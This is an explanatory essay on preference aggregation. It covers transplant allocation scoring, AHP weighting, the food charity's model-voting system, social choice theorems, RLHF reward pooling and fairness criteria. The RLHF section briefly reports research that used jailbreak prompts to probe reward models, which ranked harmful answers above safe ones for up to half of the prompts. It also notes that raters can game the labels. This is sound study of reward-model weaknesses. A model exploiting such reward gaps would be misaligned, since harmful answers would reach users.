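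*Continuous distribution* removes such boundaries. A rating scale gives each candidate between 0 and 1 on every attribute, and the software multiplies each rating by the attribute's weight and adds up the results. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the weights, which total 100, and the formulas for the ratings. For adults, the rating for urgency is

(25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

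where *d* is the number of days the candidate can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. Someone who can expect half a year gets a rating of 0.17, not 0.5, so most of the points go to people close to death. The scale for survival after a transplant is a straight line, on which each expected year, up to five, is worth 5 points. These curves are value judgements as much as the weights are.

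Suppose a donor with type O blood dies 250 miles from one candidate's hospital and 900 miles from another's. The nearby candidate is expected to survive the coming year without a transplant, and to live four of the next five years with one. The distant candidate is expected to live half of the coming year without a transplant, and three of the next five years with one.

| Attribute | Weight in 2023 | Nearby candidate | Distant candidate |
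|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 0.00 → 0.0 | 0.17 → 4.2 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 0.80 → 20.0 | 0.60 → 15.0 |
| Blood type (AB; O) | 5 | 0.00 → 0.0 | 1.00 → 5.0 |
| Antibodies and height | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 18, or a past living donor | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance | 10 | 0.86 → 8.6 | 0.74 → 7.4 |
| Total | 100 | 28.6 | 31.6 |

The distant candidate gets the first offer because the score compensates people with type O blood, who can accept organs only from type O donors.

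### Weights from the Analytic Hierarchy Process

OPTN collected the community's priorities using the *Analytic Hierarchy Process* (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare attributes two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). For example, a participant might judge urgency 3 times as important as waiting time and 5 times as important as distance, and waiting time twice as important as distance.

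| | Urgency | Waiting time | Distance | Cube root of row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Waiting time | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Distance | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Dividing each cube root by the sum of all three, 3.80, gives the weights. Saaty's procedure takes them from the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three attributes.

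The answers are slightly inconsistent, since 3 × 2 is 6 and the person said 5. Saaty's consistency check measures this using the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals the number of attributes when the answers are perfectly consistent and is higher otherwise. Here it is 3.004. Subtracting 3 and dividing by 2 gives 0.002. Dividing that by 0.58, the average value for tables filled in at random, gives a consistency ratio of 0.003, which is below Saaty's usual limit of 0.1.

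Passing the check shows that a person's answers agreed with each other on one occasion, but not that the person would give the same answers a week later. Someone with perfectly coherent views can also fail. If urgency is 5 times as important as waiting time, and waiting time is 5 times as important as distance, then urgency should be 25 times as important as distance, but the scale stops at 9. Answers of 5, 5 and 9 give a consistency ratio just over 0.1, so they fail.

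A well-known objection to AHP is *rank reversal*, in which adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed that adding a copy of an existing option can cause this. Suppose urgency and waiting time have equal weight, B is 4 times as urgent as A, and A has waited 3 times as long as B. AHP in its original form divides each attribute's total among the candidates, so B gets 0.8 for urgency and 0.25 for waiting time and leads A by 0.525 to 0.475. If a third candidate identical to B joins the list, the urgency points are split between B and the new candidate, and A leads B by 0.356 to 0.322. The lung score avoids this because it uses fixed rating scales, so a candidate's points don't depend on who else is waiting.

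The meaning of "3 times as important" is less clear. Urgency might matter far more than distance when the choice is between a dying patient 100 miles away and a stable one 90 miles away, but not when the organ would spoil on the way to the dying patient. A ratio of importance has a definite meaning only if everyone has the same ranges of urgency and distance in mind. AHP also treats the answers as ratios in Stevens's sense, although someone who picks 6 may mean only "quite a lot more" and not twice as much as a 3.

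### The kidney and pancreas exercises

OPTN ran AHP exercises for kidneys and pancreases from January to March 2022. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people took part in the kidney exercise.

| Group | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% |
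| Patients, including recipients and relatives | 10% |
| Staff of organ procurement organisations | 8% |
| Tissue-matching laboratory staff | 6% |
| General public and others | 1% |

OPTN calculated the weights once with all participants counted equally, which favoured the hospital professionals, and once with the six groups counted equally. In the second version, a group of about four people had as much influence as a group of about 280. Larkin warns the committees not to treat either version as a public opinion survey.

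Participants compared patients instead of abstract attributes, which partly solved the problem of ranges. A candidate who had waited 10 to 15 years represented waiting time, and one who could no longer have dialysis represented medical urgency. Four days after the exercise opened, OPTN had to clarify the description of a "very nearby" candidate. It told participants to assume that the alternative candidate was so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight.

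Overall, participants put the medically urgent candidate first, followed by the one who was biologically hardest to match. Children and past living donors came next, about level with each other. They were followed, in order, by candidates with the best expected survival, those with the longest waits, people who needed a kidney after a liver transplant and the very nearby candidate. The overall preferences in all 28 comparisons fit this order.

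The strength of the preferences is less clear. Larkin found that the weights varied between groups and that people within each group also disagreed, which left many comparisons with moderate or equal results. AHP users commonly combine answers with a geometric mean. If one person answers "4 times as important" and another answers "a quarter as important", the mean is equal importance, the same result as if both had been indifferent.

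Together, the 390 participants in the pancreas exercise ranked hard-to-match candidates first and placement efficiency, which covers distance, last. *Continuous Distribution of Pancreata Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (White, 2022) reports that laboratory staff, who test whether donors and patients match, strongly preferred a hard-to-match candidate to one with a long wait. The other five groups, including patients, had only a moderate preference. When the choice was between a past living donor and a candidate with a long wait, four groups moderately preferred the donor and two rated the candidates equally. Some hospital professionals gave extreme priority to children, though commenters pointed out that hardly any children need a pancreas.

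The list of attributes also affects the result. Four of the eight kidney attributes (childhood, past donation, waiting time and need after a liver transplant) belong to one goal, patient access. A participant who rated every pair of attributes as equally important would have given patient access half of the total weight and urgency one eighth. OPTN could have changed this default by asking people to compare the goals first.

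Many comments on the kidney exercise described priorities that no single weight can represent. Several participants wanted distance to count for more when the kidney was of lower quality and a long journey would damage it. One wanted children to come first for the best fifth of kidneys and hard-to-match adults to come first for the rest. The committees later built some conditions like these into the rating scales. For example, their draft kidney score gave children extra points only for certain kidneys, mainly the better ones.

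### The weights hidden in the old lung rules

Instead of asking people for weights, Stewart and colleagues inferred them from the rankings that the old lung rules produced. They took the 6,466 lists that the software generated for adult donors' lungs in 2018, with an average of 402 candidates each, and fitted a logit model for rankings. For two adults, the result is

score = 0.040 × medical priority − 0.007 × nautical miles ± 1.008

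with a plus for candidates who have the donor's blood type and a minus for the others. The model's order matched the original for about 90 per cent of pairs of candidates in a typical list.

To compare the attributes, the researchers calculated the difference in points between the best and worst values of each. The difference was 30.9 points for distance, 3.8 for medical priority, 2.0 for blood type and 1.6 for age, so distance had about 81 per cent of the total. That share depends on a range of 0 to 4,415 miles. Under the same scoring rules, distance would have 7 points and about 48 per cent of the total if the farthest candidate were 1,000 miles away, and only 1.75 points, fewer than medical priority or blood type, if the farthest were 250 miles away.

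The exchange rate between two attributes doesn't depend on the range. In this model, 25 points of medical priority are worth about 143 miles, so a candidate with a priority of 45 would rank ahead of one with a priority of 70 who was 150 miles farther away. Stewart and colleagues explain that this rate is an average of two extremes, because the old rules ignored distance within a zone and gave it absolute priority between zones.

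These weights and the AHP results concern different organs, and lungs tolerate travel less well than kidneys. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that the old rules favoured nearby patients while the community cares about them least. The lung committee had a better comparison because it looked at the revealed weights alongside its own lung AHP results. Stewart and colleagues think such comparisons are the main use of revealed weights, which describe what a policy does rather than what anyone intended. The people who drew the circles probably didn't know about the 143-mile figure.

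### Choosing outcomes instead of weights

OPTN next tested the kidney weights in a simulator that reruns past allocations under new rules. The first set of simulations, reported in October 2022, included a scenario based on the AHP results along with deliberately extreme ones. Larkin and White report in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* that every scenario gave fewer transplants than the existing policy to candidates whose antibodies rule out at least 98 per cent of donors, even though the community had ranked hard-to-match candidates near the top. Kidneys also travelled farther in every scenario except one that put a high weight on distance. The AHP participants had given distance very little importance, but public commenters repeatedly raised travel as a concern.

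People can think that a patient's location is a poor reason to give them a kidney and still object to a system in which most kidneys travel much farther. The AHP questions covered only the first of these views. To judge such a system from the weights alone, participants would have had to work out the results of thousands of allocations in their heads.

From November 2022 to March 2023, the committees worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had already helped the lung committee to choose its weights. The MIT team trained a machine-learning model to predict the simulator's results almost instantly. The committees then started from the outcomes they wanted:

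- The kidney committee wrote an objective for each attribute, such as maximising access for candidates whose antibodies rule out at least 99.9 per cent of donors.
- It added constraints, including that racial, gender and geographic disparities could be no worse than under the existing policy.
- The software simulated more than 50,000 policies and searched for weights that met the objectives within the constraints.
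- The MIT team relaxed some constraints in steps to show what each one cost. It let travel distance rise by 10, 25 and 50 per cent, and let the transplant rate for the fifth of candidates with the best expected survival fall by 3 and 5 per cent.

Longer journeys reduced some of the disparities. Slightly lowering the transplant rate for candidates with the best prospects let people who had waited a long time get kidneys sooner. In March 2023 the committee picked four policies for a second round of full simulations.

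The search also showed that, under the first rating scale for blood type, candidates with type B could have lost access unless blood type had a very high weight. Asking people how important each factor was could not have revealed this problem. The committee replaced the scale with one based on how many candidates compete for each compatible donor.

Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, concludes that the weights changed from being mainly statements of values to being design features in an optimisation. Distance gets a weight of 15 because that number, together with the other weights, produces an acceptable set of transplants, deaths and journeys, not because anyone thinks distance deserves 15 per cent of the attention. A very different set of weights might do equally well. Committee members now judge whether one predicted pattern of results is better than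 another, rather than how much one attribute matters compared with another, and those results are closer to what patients will experience.

The value judgements are now in the choice of measures and limits. A limit of "no worse than the existing policy" makes today's racial disparities the standard of acceptability. The committee measured most disparities as the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest transplant rates, which can shrink because the best-off group gets fewer transplants. The committee also tried to maximise recipients' median waiting time, reasoning that a higher figure means the policy is reaching the people who have waited longest. Outside a simulation, the figure would also rise if everyone waited longer.

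Larkin and White note that the simulator assumes hospitals will accept and refuse the same kinds of offers as before. It therefore can't predict how people will react to a new policy, which later became the central problem for lungs.

As of May 2026, this work had not led to a policy proposal for kidneys or pancreases, and OPTN listed the framework and modelling for both organs as still in process. In September 2023, OPTN's board had told the kidney and pancreas committees to consider how any new score would affect the number of donated organs that go unused. In January, OPTN's executive committee approved a project called "Optimizing Liver Allocation" for development (OPTN, 2026). *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation using AHP* (Alcorn) mentions plans for an AHP exercise on hearts. Hearts were still allocated by tiers when *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* (Dale, Cheng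 and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the US rules.

### The lung score in use

Before the lung score began, Valapour and colleagues simulated several versions of it and predicted 36 to 47 per cent fewer deaths on the waiting list. The reduction was larger in versions that gave less weight to distance. The 2026 review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* reports that, in early results, transplant rates have risen and waiting-list mortality has fallen. The whole country adopted the score at once, so there is no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have other causes.

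In September 2023, within seven months of the score's introduction, OPTN changed the allocation rules to improve access for candidates with type O blood, who had been at a disadvantage. It was planning a further correction when another problem arose. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, documented a rise in lungs allocated out of sequence, meaning that someone had bypassed the order on the list. The rise correlated with the introduction of the new score. A list that ranks candidates across half the country can involve many hospitals and long flights, and HRSA was concerned that this complexity encouraged people to bypass it.

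On 20 November 2025 the board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight of distance from 10 to 15 and cut every other weight in proportion. Urgency, for example, fell from 25 to 23.61. The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and will lapse after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently. Public comment closed on 3 July.

The board also replaced the rating scale for distance with a much steeper one, which was a bigger change than the new weight. The hypothetical candidates from the 2023 table illustrate the effect of each.

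| | Nearby candidate | Distant candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 weights and scale | 28.6 | 31.6 |
| New weights, 2023 distance scale | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| New weights and new distance scale | 31.8 | 28.1 |

With the new weights alone, the distant candidate would still have come first, but the new scale reverses the order. Being 900 miles away instead of 250 used to lower a candidate's score by 1.2 points and now lowers it by 7.65, more than six times as much. The weight of distance rose by only half, so the published weights alone don't show most of this change. A candidate 900 miles away used to outrank an otherwise identical candidate who was 250 miles away and sure to survive the year, provided the distant candidate was expected to live less than about 278 days without a transplant. That threshold is now about 119 days.

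Most public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* opposed it. Directors of transplant programmes in California and Washington noticed the steeper scale and argued that the change would reduce access for their patients and undo one of the main purposes of the 2023 policy. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objected that the board had acted without prior public comment and despite unanimous opposition from its own lung committee. In letters the group helped organise, patients and relatives also cited initial modelling that suggested more deaths among high-risk candidates.

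Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution, first criticised the change and then partly defended it. Sinha suggested that a heavier weight on distance might discourage hospitals from keeping candidates on the list until they are extremely ill, but accepted that deaths on the waiting list might rise for a time. Sinha pointed out that cutting the other weights in proportion preserves the balance among them. This is correct, so the dispute is over how much weight distance should have relative to survival.

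The board changed that rate to improve compliance. It didn't claim that the community had come to care more about distance. OPTN expects the change to reduce out-of-sequence allocation but not end it. When people bypass the list, the priorities in its formula don't decide who gets the lungs, so the board had a reason to give up some of those priorities for a list that people would follow. Whether it gave up too much depends on how many lungs go back to being allocated in list order and how many distant patients die waiting. OPTN plans to track both and give its lung committee monthly figures.

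## A food charity that gave its stakeholders models and votes

OPTN asked the transplant community for its priorities, but OPTN's committees and board chose the weights. In Pittsburgh, a food charity and a team of researchers designed a system that would give the people they consulted a say in every decision, by having a model of each person's judgement vote on where each donation should go.

The charity, 412 Food Rescue, passes on food that shops and canteens can't use in time. A donor phones in, a dispatcher picks a recipient such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often made the convenient choice, so a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that suggests recipients. It had to balance efficiency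 (a short journey) against equity (more food for those in greater need). The two can conflict because many donors are in wealthier areas.

### Two models of each person

The team built models for 23 participants: three of the charity's employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who answered together) and six donors. It left out the people who eat the food because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought they knew too little about how the food reached them. Staff of the recipient organisations represented their interests.

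Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions, each asking which of two invented organisations should get a donation. The descriptions covered eight factors: travel time, number of clients, the neighbourhood's income, poverty rate and access to fresh food, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations, and the type of food. The team then fitted a probit model with separate weights for each person, as Noothigattu and colleagues had done for Moral Machine visitors, but with far more answers per weight.

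Participants who stayed in the study also wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each factor. Most of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the learned model. The researchers tested both models on 50 new questions and showed them to the participant without revealing which was which. Ten of 15 people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. Among the 14 with test results, the learned models predicted 83 per cent of answers on average and the handwritten ones 78 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the learned models, since many participants retrained them after writing their rules.

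One manager at a recipient organisation chose the handwritten rules, which predicted 76 per cent of the manager's answers, over a learned model that predicted 90 per cent. The manager thought that policy should come from principles and distrusted case-by-case answers. One of the charity's employees chose the learned model because she found it more practical. Her handwritten rules favoured poor areas, but the paired questions made her think about daily operations, and the model fitted to her answers gave heavy weight to travel time. A survey that used only one of these methods would have recorded only one side of her view and given her no chance to choose between the two.

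Eight participants left before this stage, including four of the six donors. The final program still included their learned models, which they had never compared with an alternative.

### A weighted Borda count

For each donation, every model ranks all eligible recipients, and the program combines the rankings using a voting rule called the *Borda count*. With *m* recipients, the first choice in each ranking gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last.

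All but one participant thought some groups should have more voting power than others. Averaging their suggestions gave the charity's staff 46 votes out of 100, recipients 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The team divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each employee's model had about 15 votes and each recipient's had 3.

Suppose that three organisations could take a donation and that the members of each group agree.

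| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Last (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry | Shelter | School club |
| Recipients | 24 | Shelter | School club | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter | Pantry | School club |
| Donors | 11 | School club | Shelter | Pantry |

The pantry gets 46 × 2 + 19 = 111 points, the shelter 46 + 24 × 2 + 19 × 2 + 11 = 143, and the school club 24 + 11 × 2 = 46. The pantry has the most first-place votes, but the shelter wins because nobody ranks it last.

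The researchers chose the Borda count partly because it tolerates errors in the models, which mispredicted about one answer in six. Procaccia, one of the program's designers, explains in the lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026) that errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse the order of two options if their true Borda scores are far enough apart.

### Who would have received the food

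The team replayed 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared the program's choices with the dispatchers'.

| | Dispatchers | Voting program |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
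| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The program spread donations more evenly, favoured poorer areas slightly and shortened the typical journey. The replay accounted for opening hours and food types, but a real recipient can also refuse a donation or fail to answer the phone, so dispatchers had a harder task than the program did.

The voting's contribution is also unclear. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so evenness alone is easy to achieve. Random choice would not have favoured poor areas, but a formula written by one employee might have. Everyone's model scored higher poverty above lower poverty, and every group put distance among its top three factors. Replaying the donations with only the employees' models would have shown whether the other groups' votes changed who got the food.

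All participants said that consulting several groups made the program seem fairer and increased their trust in it, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity. Employees who had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives found that the volunteers' models varied widely. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and food access. These reactions come from a small, self-selected group paid $10 an hour, and there was no comparison group. One donor called the program fair because he had come to trust the researchers.

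### A simpler tool without votes

Lee and colleagues planned to deploy the program next, but Procaccia's 2026 lecture still presents only results on historical data. The charity now uses a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits, described in Food Rescue Hero's *2024*, a round-up of updates to the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use. The tool removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, moving up those that are close to the donor or haven't received food recently.

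Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the tool to work with Min Kyung Lee, *WeBuildAI*'s first author, but doesn't describe individual models or voting. Lee and colleagues call this kind of arrangement mediated participation, in which stakeholders inform the designers, who keep control. Food insecurity figures don't cover all the areas the platform's partners serve, so the tool ranks recipients using only the platform's own records. This leaves out the factors that mattered most to the disappointed volunteer.

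Dispatchers still make the final choice. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge reports that deliveries have doubled since the launch for the quarter of recipients that had been getting the fewest. That is encouraging, but Ridge gives no comparison group, and some organisations selected for an unusually low count would have received more deliveries anyway.

### When the vote and the total disagree

The Borda count uses only the order of recipients in each model's ranking, not the size of the gaps in utility between them. Suppose 60 people prefer recipient X to recipient Y by 1 unit of utility each, and 40 prefer Y to X by 3 units each. X wins the vote by 60 to 40, but Y has the higher total utility, because choosing Y over X gains the 40 people a total of 120 units and loses the other 60 people a total of 60.

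The second result depends on one unit of utility meaning the same for everyone. Because each person's scale has an arbitrary unit, an analyst could multiply the first group's utilities by 4 without changing their preferences, and X would then lead by 240 to 120. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show which scaling was right, since nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's. On this view, anyone who adds up different people's utilities is making a value judgement and can't present the total as a scientific finding.

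John Harsanyi, another economist, defended such comparisons in 1955. Harsanyi argued that people constantly make them by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes, and that evidence about how people resemble one another can improve these judgements. Harsanyi also proved that if the preferences of every individual and of society as a whole satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not supply the weights, so Robbins's objection still applies when a designer has to choose them. Few people doubt that a family loses more by going without dinner than a volunteer loses by driving an extra mile, but it is much harder to say how many extra miles would equal the loss of the dinner.

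A designer can avoid the comparison by using rankings alone, but Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 what this costs. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
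- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda count violates the second condition. With only X and Y available, X wins by 60 points to 40. Suppose a third recipient, Z, then opens for the afternoon. The 60 people rank the options X, Y, Z, and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X gets 120 points, Y gets 60 + 80 = 140, and Z gets 40. Y wins, although nobody has changed their preference between X and Y. Adding a candidate could reverse an AHP ranking in a similar way.

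The change could be good if the 40 put X last because they strongly object to it, but they would submit the same ranking if they barely cared. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it doesn't rule out adding up comparable utilities. Amartya Sen later showed that the theorem still holds if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another but can't compare those strengths between people.

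### How averaging treats a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging people's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for driverless cars, usually gives a minority less influence than its share of the population. They analyse a population of two groups, each with members who all agree with one another, and count how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

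Suppose 70 per cent of people care only about travel time and 30 per cent care only about poverty. Averaging their preferences gives time a weight of 0.7 and poverty a weight of 0.3. When the two factors favour different recipients, the minority wins only if the difference in poverty is at least 2.3 times the difference in time, measured on comparable scales. If the options are spread evenly in all directions, as Feffer and colleagues assume, the minority wins 26 per cent of these disputes. Under their formula, a minority of 30 per cent does worse the more the groups disagree.

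| Choices on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

These figures assume that everyone reports their weights honestly. A majority that knows how the average works can do better by exaggerating. In the example, it could report a weight of −0.43 on poverty, as if it wanted to keep food away from poor areas. The average weight on poverty is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or about zero, and only travel time counts. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, where neither group can gain by changing only its own report. No stable outcome exists if the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed.

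Moral Machine visitors had no reason to exaggerate, since nobody had told them that a car would use the average of their answers. The result is more relevant to a system whose designers announce the rule for combining answers and keep collecting them.

The Borda count can also be manipulated. In the example with X, Y and Z, the 60 supporters of X could make X win by pretending to prefer Z to Y. X would then have 120 points, Z 100 and Y 80. Lee and colleagues think such tactics would hardly ever work in their system, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. That is plausible for elaborate tactics, but a large food pantry could improve its chances in almost every vote just by favouring large organisations.

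Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. *Random dictatorship* picks one person at random and applies that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30 per cent minority wins 30 per cent of disputes on average. Economists have called the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. That objection is strong if a single draw sets the ethics of a whole fleet of cars, but weaker for a food charity, which could draw again for each donation so that the results balance out over thousands of them.

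### Pooled ratings in chatbot training

The charity's designers knew whose answers they were using and chose a voting rule, whereas chatbot developers often pool ratings from many people without choosing a rule. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits one utility function to all the comparisons and trains the chatbot to favour answers with high utility. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard method assumes all raters have the same underlying preferences, although their values and expertise differ.

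Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted utility then ranks answers by their Borda count, which they define as an answer's average chance of winning against the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the reason. A Bradley-Terry model fits best when its predicted average win rate for each answer *y* matches the observed one:

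observed win rate of *y* = average over *z* of 1 / (1 + e^(−[*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*)]))

where *z* stands for the answers that *y* might face. The right-hand side rises with *u*(*y*), so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher utility.

If X, Y and Z are now three chatbot answers and the raters compare every pair equally often, X beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, and Y always beats Z. The average win rates are 60 per cent for X, 70 per cent for Y and 20 per cent for Z. With Z's utility set to 0, the best fit gives X about 1.24 and Y about 1.55. The model predicts that 58 per cent of raters would choose Y over X, but 60 per cent chose X. More ratings would not correct this, because the error comes from describing two groups with one set of utilities.

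Pooled utility can also favour a majority that has little at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students don't find out how they could afford college.

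The paper also proves that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. The data would look the same whether the poorer students cared slightly or desperately. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that repeated answers from one known person could help, because under the Bradley-Terry model people answer more consistently when the gap in utility between two options is larger. But raters in a pooled data set may be anonymous and give only one answer each. Even with repeated answers, the unit of utility would still depend on how noisily each person answers.

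Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, in which half of the comparisons favour helpful answers and half favour harmless ones. They used *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model fitted only to the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52 per cent of the prompts. A model fitted to the harmlessness ratings did so for only 4 per cent, but it identified helpful answers no better than chance. The pooled model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent. The researchers then fitted a range of possible utilities to each answer, wide where the ratings conflicted, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range. Their best version cut the figure to 13 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy in identifying helpful answers.

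The Borda result assumes that the model can give any utility to any answer. If utility must instead be a weighted sum of features, the fit can be worse than a Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that such a model can rank option A below option B even when everyone prefers A, which a Borda count never does. In their example, A and B are almost identical, so the other comparisons determine the weights, and those weights put A below B.

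Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as the judge's preferences in SEED-SET's grid test could, and no single utility can represent a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that a cycle among the options becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters who understand the rule can influence the result through the labels they give.

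*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends collecting ratings on separate dimensions, each with its own method, to avoid mixing different kinds of judgement. Developers could then treat questions of fact differently from questions of values, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each dimension, which the paper leaves open.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the food charity's design, with a separate utility model for each person and a voting rule to combine them. To reduce the number of ratings each person must give, it describes each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared patterns. A person whose values don't fit these patterns would get an inaccurate model, which would then vote for the wrong answers. High average accuracy could hide this problem. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a system can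 match a population's overall answers while consistently misrepresenting particular groups. Developers can check for this by reporting accuracy for each group, or by showing people their own models, as the researchers in Pittsburgh did.

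## Asking people which algorithms are fair

A developer who compares a model's results across groups has to decide which figures ought to match. Computer scientists have proposed many *group fairness* criteria, each requiring some figure to be equal for every group, and have proved that the best-known ones conflict. Developers can't decide mathematically which one to give up, so several research teams have asked members of the public, and the answers have differed widely.

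### Three criteria on one table

Suppose a tool labels defendants as high risk if it predicts that they will reoffend. Groups A and B each have 100 defendants, of whom 50 in A and 20 in B would reoffend. These shares, 50 and 20 per cent, are the groups' *base rates*. Three criteria are in common use:

- *Equal selection rates*, also called demographic or statistical parity, require the tool to flag the same share of each group.
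- *Equal error rates* require that people who would not reoffend are equally likely to get a high-risk label in both groups (the false positive rate), and that the tool is equally likely to miss people who would (the false negative rate).
- *Equal meaning of a score* requires that a flagged person is equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to.

In the table, each column for group B matches group A on one criterion and fails the other two.

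| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal meaning | Group B, equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would reoffend | 40 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Flagged, would not reoffend | 10 | 16 | 4 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 20% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% | 37.5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Flagged people who would reoffend | 80% | 50% | 80% | 40% |

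The last column is the best case for equal selection rates. The tool flags everyone in group B who would reoffend, but it has to flag 30 other people to reach 50.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict between error rates and meaning with an equation that holds within any group:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. In Chouldechova's data on COMPAS, the risk tool at the centre of the racial bias dispute, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With these base rates and equal PPV and FNR, the FPR for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times that for white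 defendants.

COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, which allows finer distinctions than two labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that finer scores don't remove the conflict. They require each score to equal the actual chance of reoffending within each group. They also require that people who would reoffend have the same average score, *y*, in both groups, and that people who would not have the same average score, *x*. Accurate scores make a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

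*p* · *y* + (1 − *p*) · *x* = *p*

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the only values that satisfy the equation for both groups are *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the tool must predict perfectly. The only other way to meet all the conditions is for the groups to have equal base rates. Meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

A perfect tool would flag the 50 people in group A and the 20 in group B who would reoffend, so its selection rates would still be unequal. Selection rates and the meaning of a flag can both be equal across the groups if the tool flags 20 people in each group and is right about 16 in each. It would then miss 34 of the 50 people who would reoffend in group A, but only 4 of the 20 in group B.

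Equal error rates ensure that innocent people in one group are no more likely to be wrongly labelled than innocent people in another. Equal meaning lets a judge read a label the same way for everyone. The case for equal selection rates is strongest when the base rates may be unreliable. Data on reoffending usually record arrests, so closer policing of one neighbourhood would raise its residents' base rate even if they behaved no differently from anyone else. Chouldechova still finds equal selection rates hard to justify for predicting reoffending, and leaves them out of the analysis.

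### Which inputs people think are fair

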